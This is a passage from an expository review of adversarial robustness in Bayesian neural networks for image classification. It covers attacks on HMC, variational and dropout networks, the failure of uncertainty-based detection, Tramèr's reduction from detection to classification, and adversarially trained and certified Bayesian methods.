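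According to Feng and colleagues, the first negative evidence in the literature came from Blaas's 2021 doctoral thesis at Oxford, which compared an HMC network with an ordinary one on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and found no difference in robustness. Two other groups reported gains the same year, one marginal and one surprisingly large, but neither released its code, so Feng and colleagues could not check the results.

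### How close was HMC to the true posterior?

Because the cancellation theorem is about the exact posterior, the HMC results are the most relevant to it. They are also the least certain.

Feng and colleagues' main table gives their HMC network 99.26% clean accuracy on MNIST, but their appendix describes training it on 10,000 images and gives an accuracy of around 96%. The two figures cannot both describe the same network under the same test. The 95.9% in the retest belongs to the network of Carbone and colleagues. Feng and colleagues also say that the HMC network has 100,000 parameters, but the four-layer architecture in their appendix would have more than 400,000. Together, these discrepancies make it hard to know exactly which network PGD defeated, though neither could make a robust accuracy of 0.6% evidence of robustness.

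The length of the chain matters more. Feng and colleagues discarded 100 draws as warm-up and kept the next 100, simulating 20 steps of size 0.001 for each. With the standard unit mass for every weight, a weight that the data don't constrain moves about 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 in a random direction per draw, so it drifts by about 0.2 over 100 draws. If the prior is much wider than that, the draws cover only a small part of it.

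A short chain would undermine the cancellation, because the weights on normal directions all stay near their starting values and the networks therefore share a slope that averaging cannot remove. The HMC average would then have much the same weakness as a single network. Izmailov and colleagues took more than 3,000 times as many steps per draw.

For the HMC network that Bortolussi and colleagues attacked, the sampler took 20 steps of 0.025 per draw. By the same estimate, an unconstrained weight would move 0.5 per draw, 25 times as far as in Feng and colleagues' chain, so the draws could differ much more. This network also held up best, at 86.4% under PGD. Better sampling might explain its resistance, but so might its lower clean accuracy, the smaller radius or the weaker attack. A corrected attack on this network at a radius of 0.1 would help separate these explanations.

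The HMC test also seems to have used a stored list of draws. Feng and colleagues kept 100 networks and used 100 to classify images, so the attacker's 10 draws per step presumably came from the defender's own list. That makes the test harsher than the theory requires, as in the worked example with stored draws. VI and MC dropout can generate new draws whenever needed and failed just as badly, so a stored list can't fully explain their failures.

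Feng and colleagues also limit their conclusions. They dispute the claim that the theorem explains robustness in experiments, but not the theorem itself in the infinite limit. They leave open whether larger HMC networks would resist attack, because training them would take a supercomputer. Their attacker always had full access to the model and its posterior, and they think it is still worth exploring how well Bayesian networks withstand transfer attacks from someone without that access.

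### Testing a Bayesian defence

Feng and colleagues based their advice for later evaluations on the errors they had found. Attackers should target the loss of the averaged prediction and remove the softmax from the loss function when the model already outputs probabilities. They should switch normalisation layers to test mode, because in training mode these layers rescale each image using statistics from the rest of its batch. Dropout and any other randomness that is part of the model should stay on.

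They also advise monitoring the gradients throughout the attack, since a gradient that vanishes while the model still predicts correctly points to a numerical fault. Carbone and colleagues had recorded their gradients and seen them shrink towards zero, but their theorem predicted this, so such a fault would have been hard to notice.

One way around the problem is to raise the radius until the model breaks. A model that still appears accurate at an infinity-norm radius of 0.5, where every image can become the same grey square, must have masked gradients. If a model survives larger radii, Feng and colleagues suggest attacking a single ordinary network built from the posterior's parameters, or a few fixed draws from the posterior, and testing the resulting images on the full average. This transfer attack can work even when the gradients of the average are useless. If PGD fails, they recommend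 AutoAttack, a standard collection of stronger attacks. They didn't need it because PGD had already broken every network.

Later papers have followed this advice unevenly. *Bayesian Low-Rank LeArning (Bella)* (2024) proposes a Bayesian method that makes small adjustments to one network instead of training many. It reports better robustness on CIFAR-10 with about as much computation as a single network, but tests this only with FGSM. Feng and colleagues' 20-point gap on the same dataset disappeared under PGD, which is a reason not to rely on such a result. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) uses both FGSM and PGD to compare an ordinary convolutional network, a Bayesian network and an ensemble, but its examples of attacked MNIST images stop at a radius of 0.05, a sixth of the usual 0.3.

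Other recent work assumes that Bayesian networks are vulnerable. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) develops attacks on the predictions of Bayesian models, from linear regression to neural networks, and estimates the gradients by sampling. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains variational networks on attacked inputs and tests them against 50-step PGD and a two-stage attack that Feng and colleagues designed to manipulate the model's uncertainty as well as its predicted label.

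## Can Bayesian uncertainty detect adversarial examples?

A Bayesian network that misclassifies attacked images could still be useful if its uncertainty were high on them, because the system could then decline to answer. This is a weaker goal than robust accuracy, and it is close to what Gal and Smith guarantee for their idealised network. Detection requires the networks in the posterior to disagree about an attacked image, even if their average has the wrong label. The first detectors built on this idea seemed to work well, but strong attacks often find inputs on which the networks agree on a wrong label, even when the attacks are designed only to change the label.

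### Dropout variance and density

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. They reasoned that an attack must leave the manifold, because moving along it to another class would visibly change the picture. The attacked image may end up far from the training images of the class the network now assigns it, or close to them but not on their part of the manifold. They built one measurement for each case.

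For images far from the assigned class, they estimated density in the network's last hidden layer, where they expected the manifold to be flatter than in pixel space. If $\phi(x)$ is that layer's output and $X_t$ is the set of training images of the assigned class $t$, the estimate is

$$\hat K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\big(-\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

A low value means that the image doesn't resemble the training images of its supposed class.

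For images close to the assigned class, they used MC dropout. They ran each image through the network 50 times and computed the variance of the predicted probabilities $p_i$:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\|p_i\|^2 - \Big\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}p_i\Big\|^2$$

This is zero when every pass gives the same probabilities, so it measures disagreement, much as mutual information does.

A logistic regression, trained on attacked and unattacked images, combined the two numbers into a single score. The unattacked images included copies with added noise about as large as the attacker's changes. Feinman and colleagues reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector scores a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random unattacked one. The detector's AUC was 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers,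 compared with 50% for guessing.

Their results already contained a warning. The table gives the share of images for which each measurement moved in the expected direction.

| Attack | MNIST, variance rose | MNIST, density fell | CIFAR-10, variance rose | CIFAR-10, density fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 95.6% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Iterated FGSM, stopped at the first error | 99.2% | 98.0% | 83.4% | 76.4% |
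| Iterated FGSM, continued well past it | 60.7% | 90.5% | 4.0% | 98.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.5% | 98.4% | 92.9% | 92.4% |

When the attack stopped just across the decision boundary, the dropout networks usually disagreed more than before. When it continued past the boundary, the variance rose for only 4.0% of the CIFAR-10 images, although the attack had no term for uncertainty. The combined detector still had an AUC of 95.4% on these images, because density fell for nearly all of them.

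### Attackers who know about the detector

None of these attacks was designed to avoid detection. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors with full knowledge of how each one worked. They defeated density and dropout variance as separate detectors, but did not test the logistic regression that combined them.

On CIFAR-10, the density detector failed even against an attack that wasn't designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner looked for the nearest adversarial example to each test image, and 80% of the time it had a higher density than the original. Feinman and colleagues had found the opposite with another version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, but their changes to CIFAR-10 images had an average length of 2.70, more than ten times that of the nearest adversarial examples. The density detector worked on MNIST, so Carlini and Wagner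 added a penalty for low density to the attack. This evaded the detector but raised the average 2-norm of the change from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to start noticing it.

Dropout variance was harder to defeat. It caught 75% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner first tried treating "detected" as an extra class for the attack to avoid, but the detector still caught 60%. They concluded that this attack failed because the variance is computed from probabilities, which differ by orders of magnitude between images, so no fixed penalty weight suited the search.

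In their second attempt, they drew several dropout networks, held them fixed, and searched for one change to the image that made every network choose the same wrong class. They left the variance out of the attack, but if enough networks agree, new dropout draws will probably agree too, and the variance will be small. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The average change grew from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, which is almost noticeable, and about fivefold to 1.1 on CIFAR-10, where it was still imperceptible.

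Carlini and Wagner called this the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken. An attacker had to fool all the dropout networks at once, which was about as hard as making an adversarial example that transfers to a separately trained network. A detector based on disagreement therefore protects only to the extent that the networks differ, and the gradients they share limit that protection.

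Their tests of other detectors also bear on the manifold picture. One detector measured how large an image's components were in directions of low variance. It worked on MNIST because the border pixels are almost always zero in real digits and slightly positive in attacked ones. Ordered by variance, the last 74 of MNIST's 784 principal components hold less than $10^{-30}$ of the total, and an attacker can avoid changing them. On CIFAR-10, the same measurement did not differ between attacked and natural images.

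Removing low-variance directions from the input made a fully connected network more robust. Attacks had to change the input nearly three times as much when the network was given only the first 25 components of each digit instead of all 784. This agrees with the idea that the network's weakness came largely from directions in which digits barely vary. But an ordinary convolutional network with unrestricted inputs was more robust than the fully connected one, and projecting its inputs in the same way didn't make it harder to fool.

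### Entropy and mutual information

Other early work used Bayesian methods to measure uncertainty instead of a trained detector. In *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) attacked four kinds of approximate Bayesian network on MNIST. FGSM made the networks less accurate and more uncertain, much as random noise did, so Rawat and colleagues concluded that uncertainty could help detect attacks. However, they tested only FGSM, and the CIFAR-10 results of Feinman and colleagues show that uncertainty can behave differently when an attack runs for longer.

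*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018), a separate paper by the two researchers behind the idealised theorem, compares kinds of uncertainty for this task. Smith and Gal mixed pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels superimposes the digits, giving an image that nobody would write. Decoding the midpoint between the digits' latent codes gives a plausible but ambiguous digit. The entropy of a dropout network's average prediction was high for both, but mutual information was clearly higher for the superimposed digits, so it looked like the better guide to whether an image was off the manifold. They also showed that the variance used by Feinman and colleagues is proportional to the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information.

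Their analysis also contains a serious problem for any such detector. Mutual information is one part of the total entropy, so it can never exceed it:

$$0 \le I(y; w) \le H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[p(y \mid x, w)]\big)$$

Any attack that makes the average prediction confident therefore also keeps the mutual information low. The attacker doesn't need to know which of these uncertainty measures the defender uses, because making the average prediction confident in the wrong class keeps them all low.

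Smith and Gal nevertheless reported that mutual information detected attacks on photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet trained on ImageNet, added dropout before a new final layer, and averaged 20 passes per image. The detector had to separate attacked images from a mixture of clean and noisy ones. These are the AUCs at an infinity-norm radius of 10/255:

| Attack | Entropy | Mutual information |
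|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Iterated FGSM | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Iterated FGSM with momentum | 0.05 | 0.66 |

An AUC of 0.07 means that the network was nearly always more confident about attacked images than about the others, so a detector that flagged unusually low entropy would have scored 0.93. An attacker could avoid that detector by stopping the attack earlier. Mutual information tended to be higher for attacked images, as expected, but it was only moderately reliable, and for FGSM it was barely better than chance.

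Even this modest result depended on errors in the code, which Feng and colleagues later examined. The normalisation layers were still in training mode, and the code scored clean, noisy and attacked images separately, so an image's uncertainty could depend on which group it belonged to.

The code also clipped the noisy images' pixel values, which ran up to 255, to between 0 and 1. This erased almost all the detail and left the images very similar. The network had little epistemic uncertainty about them, and because they counted as unattacked images, they made the attacked ones look uncertain by comparison. Finally, the code applied softmax twice, which weakened the attack.

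With these errors corrected, Feng and colleagues found that rejecting the most uncertain images did not remove attacked images any faster than clean ones. Mutual information worked no better than total entropy. They also tried a stronger attack, which first fooled the network with dropout switched off and then took 40 steps to lower the uncertainty of the dropout average. This attack cut accuracy on attacked images to 2% and made the detector reject clean images first.

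### Selective accuracy

Feng and colleagues used the same kind of test on networks they trained themselves. Half the test images are clean and half are attacked. The system rejects the most uncertain share $r$ of the images, and the selective accuracy is the share of the remaining images it classifies correctly. Averaging this accuracy over rejection rates from 0% to 99% gives one score, which depends on both how many attacks succeed and how well uncertainty identifies the successful ones.

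Suppose the network classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked image incorrectly. A detector that rejects images at random leaves the mix of clean and attacked images unchanged and scores 50%. A perfect detector rejects the attacked images first, so accuracy reaches 100% once half the images are gone. A detector that rejects all the clean images first drives accuracy down to zero. Feng and colleagues give 87.5% and 12.5% as the limits for these last two cases, treating the rise and fall in accuracy as linear.

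The lines are in fact curved, because the number of remaining images shrinks as the system rejects more. For the perfect detector, accuracy is $0.5/(1-r)$ until half the images are gone, and the average is

$$\int_0^{1/2}\frac{0.5}{1-r}\,dr + \frac{1}{2} = \frac{\ln 2}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \approx 84.7\%$$

The corresponding minimum is 15.3%. An attack that leaves some images correctly labeled can push the score above the maximum, since those images don't count as errors.

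The attacks were FGSM, 40 steps of PGD on the label, and a two-stage attack. The last takes the same 40 PGD steps, then 40 more that lower the entropy of the average prediction while staying within the allowed region around the original image. The table of average selective accuracy uses the standard radii, with a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and method | FGSM | PGD on the label | Two-stage attack |
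|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST, MC dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| MNIST, mean-field VI | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| MNIST, function-space VI | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, MC dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, mean-field VI | 62.0% | 30.7% | 24.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, function-space VI | 69.6% | 30.9% | 24.2% |
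| CIFAR-10, MC dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, mean-field VI | 82.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-10, function-space VI | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

Under FGSM, all these networks look like useful detectors, which explains the optimism of Rawat and colleagues. Under PGD, all the approximate methods score well below 50%, so they are more certain about attacked images than about clean ones. Although PGD had no term for uncertainty, it keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, which makes the network increasingly confident in the wrong class. On CIFAR-10 this already brings the score close to the minimum, so the second stage adds little. The second stage matters more on MNIST, except with MC dropout, where the two-stage attack was slightly weaker than plain PGD.

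HMC is a partial exception, although Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing. On MNIST, the HMC network scored 60.2% even under the two-stage attack, which is better than random rejection. It was also less confident in its errors. Under PGD, its average negative log-likelihood on the accepted images was 4.1, compared with 7.5 to 10.4 for the approximate methods. On Fashion-MNIST, it was again the best of the four but worse than random rejection.

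Better sampling could explain this advantage, since it is harder to make all the draws confidently wrong when they differ more. But the HMC network apparently trained on only 10,000 images, and less data also leaves a model more uncertain. Its chain was also short. On a mix of clean images and images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3, its average selective accuracy was 99.95%, while Gal and Smith's HMC network changed 23% of its labels under noise of up to 0.2. The architectures and data differ, but one would expect this difference if the unused weights in Feng and colleagues' chain never spread out over their prior.

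### Images from another dataset

Bayesian networks are normally good at recognising images that don't belong to any of their classes, and Feng and colleagues tested whether an attacker could also undo this ability. They gave the MNIST networks a half-and-half mixture of digits and clothing, with the clothing as the foreign images. The Fashion-MNIST networks got the same kind of mixture, with the digits as the foreign images. The CIFAR-10 networks got CIFAR-10 photographs and foreign images of house numbers from SVHN. A foreign image has no right label, so accepting one always counts as an error. The attacker changed only the foreign images, to make the network more certain about them.

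Without an attack, the average selective accuracy was between 75% and 84%, often near the maximum. After PGD, the HMC networks scored 47% on MNIST and 45% on Fashion-MNIST, a little worse than random. The approximate methods scored between 15% and 21%. All three CIFAR-10 networks scored about 15.3%, which is the minimum, so they rejected practically every photograph of their own classes before any of the house numbers. After FGSM, the same three networks scored above 70%.

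### The manifold or the posterior?

The simple argument for detection is that attacked images lie off the manifold and that the networks in the posterior disagree there. If an attacked image has low uncertainty, at least one of these claims is false for that image and that set of networks.

The earlier example with 700 normal directions shows how an ideal posterior should behave. Its 100 stored draws had independent slopes in those directions, and an attack at radius 0.3 cut the average probability of the right class from 0.98 to 0.16. The attack changes the label but also raises the entropy from 0.13 to 0.63 bits, so a detector would flag the input. In Feng and colleagues' tests, networks with approximate posteriors became more certain instead. Either their draws' slopes off the manifold agree far more than those in the example, or the attack found errors along the manifold.

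The house numbers help distinguish these possibilities. A change of 8/255 can't turn a photograph of a house number into a photograph of a frog or a truck, so these images remain far from the CIFAR-10 manifold after the attack. Yet the approximate networks had lower uncertainty on them than on real CIFAR-10 photographs, so being off the manifold does not guarantee disagreement for these networks. This doesn't show whether ordinary adversarial examples lie on the manifold, but it means we don't have to assume that they do.

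It is still unclear whether these failures come from the approximation or from Bayesian inference itself. The gap between HMC and the other methods on MNIST suggests that the approximation is at least partly responsible. To find out, one could use new draws from long, independent HMC chains to classify images that fool an approximate network with low uncertainty. If the new draws disagreed, the approximate posterior was too narrow. If they were also confidently wrong, the problem would be the prior and architecture, as in the toy ReLU network whose draws all made the same error.

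A separate test could locate the errors using a dataset with a known manifold, such as the FONTS letters of Stutz and colleagues. If an attack restricted to directions normal to the manifold could still make posterior samples agree confidently on a wrong class, the posterior would be failing off the manifold. If the attack had to move along the manifold to do this, the off-manifold account would be incomplete.

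Gaussian processes offer some evidence about the role of inference, because they don't require anyone to sample network weights. In an early and hopeful study, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, found that simple uncertainty thresholds on Gaussian processes already rejected adversarial examples in many cases. A year later the same researchers attacked the uncertainty directly. *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* looks for the smallest change that satisfies two conditions:

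$$\min_{\delta}\|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{with} \quad \mathrm{conf}(x+\delta) > 0.95, \quad \mathrm{unc}(x+\delta) \le \mathrm{unc}(x)$$

The attack must make the Gaussian process confident in the wrong class without raising its uncertainty above the level for the original image. It caused a misclassification on every image, although the model's confidence in the wrong class often stopped at about 0.948. The uncertainty condition barely affected the average size of the change to the image, which rose from 0.029 to 0.030 for telling 3s from 8s and stayed at 0.053 for 1s and 9s.

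These images also fooled a Bayesian neural network, which was often both confident and certain about its errors. When Carlini–Wagner examples computed on an ordinary network fooled the Bayesian network, it was usually uncertain. This difference suggests that different Bayesian models become certain for similar reasons, and that an attacker can exploit this without access to the target model.

Poor sampling of weights can't explain why the Gaussian process failed. But the process learned from only 750 examples of two classes at a time, and Gaussian process classification needs some approximation, so the experiment doesn't test exact inference on a realistic problem.

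### From detection to classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detection isn't much easier than classification if the detector must withstand every attack within a given radius, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong. A detector is robust on an image at radius $\epsilon$ if it accepts the clean image with the right label and, for every change of size up to $\epsilon$, either rejects the result or still labels it correctly. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that labels the image correctly for every change of size up to $\epsilon/2$.

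The classifier first runs the detector on the input $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts, the classifier uses its label. If the detector rejects, the classifier searches all the points within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that point's label. At least one such point exists, because the original image $x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$. Whichever point $x'$ the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

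$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

The detector is robust within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so any point it accepts there has the right label. The same idea underlies error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

This construction is impractical for deep networks because it requires searching every nearby point. But it needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data, rather than computation, seems to limit robust classifiers. A claim of 90% robust detection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 should therefore be as surprising as a claim of 90% robust classification at 4/255, where the best classifiers of the time reached about 79% without extra data. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any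 known.

The reduction also applies to Bayesian detectors. A network that met Gal and Smith's conditions out to a useful radius would amount to a robust classifier at half that radius, trained only on ordinary data. The reduction does not rule out detecting weak attacks, or attacks by someone unaware of the detector, and dropout variance did catch 95% of Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 examples when the attacker did not know about it. For informed attackers, Tramèr compares detectors with training on attacked images, which he calls the only empirical defence to have stood the test of time.

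## Does Bayesian averaging help a network trained against attacks?

Networks trained only on clean images, Bayesian or not, keep almost no accuracy under a full-strength PGD attack. Training on attacked images works much better, and since 2018 researchers have tried to combine it with Bayesian averaging. To show that the averaging helps, a Bayesian network has to beat a single network trained against the same attacks.

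### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it, looks for the weights with the lowest loss after the attacker has done its worst:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y,\,w)\Big]$$

Each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current network, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. In *Adv-BNN*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) point out that for a small radius $\epsilon$, this is roughly the same as adding a penalty on the loss gradient. For the infinity norm, the penalty is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

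Ordinary training does not change the slopes normal to the manifold because no training image lies off it. Adversarial training adds off-manifold images. In the line example, an attacker with radius 0.1 can lower the logit at (1, 0) from 4 to $3.6 - 0.1|a|$. The loss now depends on $a$, and training pushes $a$ towards zero.

RobustBench is the main public leaderboard for networks trained against attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on it at a radius of 8/255. RobustBench scores them with AutoAttack, which combines three white-box attacks with Square, a random search that needs no gradient. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that with this mixture, masked gradients are unlikely to inflate a score.

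*Auto-ART* (2026) reports a score of 70.69% for a 2023 network by Wang and colleagues. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks that network fifth on the leaderboard and a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first, so the best published score is above 70.69%.

Adversarial training also reduces how much slopes normal to the manifold vary between networks, and the two Bayesian arguments rely on those slopes varying freely. Suppose the line example has 100 training points at (1, 0), each contributing the likelihood of its label after the worst attack at radius 0.1. If $a$ has a prior standard deviation of 10, its posterior standard deviation is about 3 with 100 points and about 0.5 with 1,000. Without the attack, it would stay at 10. Adversarial training makes each network more robust, but the networks also disagree less off the manifold, so there is less for averaging to correct.

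### Adv-BNN and its re-evaluation

Adv-BNN puts the attack inside mean-field VI and maximises

$$\sum_i \min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[\log p(y_i \mid x_i+\delta_i,\, w)\big] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

This objective differs from the usual one in that the images are attacked and a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 reduces the influence of the prior. The method doubles the number of parameters. Liu and colleagues found that 10 to 20 draws were enough to classify an image.

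The Adv-BNN paper reported large gains in accuracy under attacks with an infinity-norm radius of 0.035, or about 9/255. On CIFAR-10, Adv-BNN kept 45.4% accuracy, compared with 31.1% for a single adversarially trained network. On STL-10, a set of larger photographs with only 5,000 training images, Adv-BNN kept 37.6% and the single network 27.4%. A Bayesian network trained on clean images was no more robust than an ordinary network.

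The original PGD attack on Adv-BNN used one new draw of the weights at each step. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, averaged the gradient over several draws at each step. Averaging matters because PGD keeps only the gradient's sign. If a pixel's gradient has a mean of one tenth of its standard deviation across draws, 20 steps with one draw each move the pixel a net 1.6 steps in the harmful direction on average, with random variation of typically 4.5 steps either way. With 40 draws averaged at every step, the average net movement is 9.5 steps.

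Zimmermann tested only STL-10 because the published code for the other datasets had problems. He also retuned the single network, which made it more robust than the one in the original comparison. A single network has no draws to average, so it has only one score at each radius.

| Network on STL-10 | Clean | 0.035, one draw per step | 0.035, averaged gradient | 0.07, one draw per step | 0.07, averaged gradient |
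|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, original | 63.2% | 27.4% | | 7.0% | |
| Single, retuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | | 10.8% | |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, trained on averaged-gradient attacks | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

Against the stronger attack, Adv-BNN is no more robust than the retuned single network. Its clean accuracy is 6 points higher at the smaller radius, but the original single network had even higher clean accuracy and was slightly less robust, so Adv-BNN may only fall between the two on the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Training Adv-BNN on the stronger attack put it slightly ahead of the retuned network, but Zimmermann thinks tuning alone could explain the difference.

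### Keeping the networks apart

Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk*, blame the shape of the approximation. Adv-BNN fits a single bell curve around one setting of the weights, so its draws are slight variants of the same network and share its weaknesses. They call this mode collapse. Their remedy is Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which trains $n$ networks together and updates each one by

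$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta \sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[k(w_j, w_i)\,\nabla_{w_j} L(w_j) - \frac{\gamma}{n}\,\nabla_{w_j} k(w_j, w_i)\Big]$$

The kernel $k$ is close to 1 for networks with similar weights and falls towards 0 as their weights become less similar. The loss-gradient term makes the networks fit the attacked images, and the $\gamma$ term pushes their weights apart.

They also add a penalty based on information gain, another name for the mutual information $I(y; w)$, written here as $I(x)$ for an image $x$. The training loss becomes

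$$L(x_{\text{adv}}, y) + \lambda\,\big|I(x) - I(x_{\text{adv}})\big|$$

where $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacked copy of $x$. The penalty is zero when the networks disagree equally about the two images. Identical networks would satisfy it trivially because they never disagree, so it needs the repulsion between networks to be of any use.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 0.035 | STL-10, clean | STL-10, 0.035 | STL-10, 0.07 |
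|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 80.3% | 31.1% | 63.2% | 27.4% | 7.0% |
| Adv-BNN | 79.7% | 37.7% | 59.9% | 31.4% | 9.1% |
| SVGD | | | 63.6% | 36.6% | 19.4% |
| SVGD with information gain | 83.6% | 50.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 27.3% |

A 20-step PGD attack with gradients averaged over the networks reduced Adv-BNN's CIFAR-10 accuracy from the reported 45.4% to 37.7%, which extends Zimmermann's finding to a second dataset. The single network's scores exactly match those in the Adv-BNN paper, so the comparison uses the original baseline, which is weaker than Zimmermann's retuned one. The full method would still lead the retuned network by about 18 points on STL-10.

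Most of that lead comes from the information-gain term. On STL-10 at 0.035, replacing the single bell curve with SVGD added 5 points and the penalty added another 12. Doan and colleagues justify the penalty with a theorem. Writing $R$ and $R_{\text{adv}}$ for the model's risk on clean and attacked images, they prove that

$$|R_{\text{adv}} - R| \le 1 - \mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_w[r_w] - \lambda\,|I(x) - I(x_{\text{adv}})|\big)\Big]$$

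where $r_w$ is close to zero when a network gives confident, matching predictions for the clean and attacked images, and very negative when it does not. The bound holds for any $\lambda \ge 0$, but the penalty only loosens it, and it is tightest at $\lambda = 0$. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the penalty to help, and the case for it rests on the experiments. It also covers only the attacked images at hand, so it does not limit the damage from a stronger attack.

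The experiments also have a weakness. Doan and colleagues attacked individual networks from the trained set at a radius of 0.015, and each network's accuracy fell to zero on the images made to fool it. By comparison, a single adversarially trained network keeps 58.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at that radius. The robustness of the average therefore comes from the networks failing on different perturbations, and in that situation averaging the gradients of their separate losses can misdirect an attack. An attack on the loss of the averaged prediction might do much more damage.

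To check for masked gradients, they ran the Square attack, which doesn't use gradients. It left 78.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 0.035, 28 points higher than under PGD, and they took this gap as evidence that the gradients were sound. Square would have exposed masking if it had beaten PGD, but an attack that much weaker could easily miss the errors that masking would hide from PGD. Feng and colleagues call the diagnosis of mode collapse interesting but did not retest the method.

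### Certified training

An attack can find errors but can't prove that none exist. Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, train Bayesian networks that come with such a proof for many test images. They use interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel with the range of values the attacker could give it and carries those ranges through the network. If two pixels can each shift by 0.1, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 on them can shift by at most 0.3. At the output, the method takes the lowest possible score for the right class and the highest for every other class.

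No attack within the radius can do more damage than these bounds allow. Most can do far less, because the ranges are computed as if neurons varied independently, when they all respond to the same altered image.

The bounds enter training through a robust likelihood, which mixes the ordinary probability of the label with its worst value in the ball around the image:

$$p_{\text{rob}}(y \mid x, w) = \lambda\, p(y \mid x, w) + (1-\lambda)\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} p(y \mid x+\delta,\, w)$$

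Wicker and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.25 and replace the minimum, which is too hard to compute, with the lower bound. The resulting likelihood can replace the usual one in HMC and several forms of variational inference.

After training, the method certifies an image by averaging, over the drawn networks, the lower bounds for the right class and the upper bounds for every other class. If the right class's average lower bound is higher than every other class's average upper bound, the averaged prediction is correct everywhere in the ball, whether or not an attacker uses gradients. The best certified accuracy was about 75% on MNIST and 73% on Fashion-MNIST, both at a radius of 0.1, and about 50% on CIFAR-10 at 1/255. Ordinary Bayesian training and training on PGD images both gave a certified accuracy of zero on MNIST, which means only that the bounds were too loose to prove anything.

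The guarantee applies to a fixed list of sampled networks. If the defender samples new networks for each query, the guarantee becomes statistical and holds only at a given confidence level. In either case, the guarantee does not depend on how well the samples represent the posterior. Only the Fashion-MNIST result uses the standard radius. The MNIST radius of 0.1 is a third of the usual one, and the CIFAR-10 radius of 1/255 is an eighth.

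The same study reports accuracy under PGD, but it used the attack code in which Feng and colleagues found the double softmax and the averaged gradients. These errors make the PGD results unreliable, including the figure of around 80% for networks trained on PGD images. They don't affect the certificates, which involve no attack.

### What the averaging contributes

Results for the certified networks don't show that averaging helps. Wicker and colleagues describe their 50% on CIFAR-10 as comparable to the best results for single networks. In Zimmermann's re-evaluation, averaging gives networks trained on PGD images little or no gain over one network. Feng and colleagues say that whatever robustness Adv-BNN still has may come entirely from the adversarial training. They cite a 2021 study by Uchendu and colleagues that found only small improvements from a similar combination of Bayesian networks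 and adversarial training.

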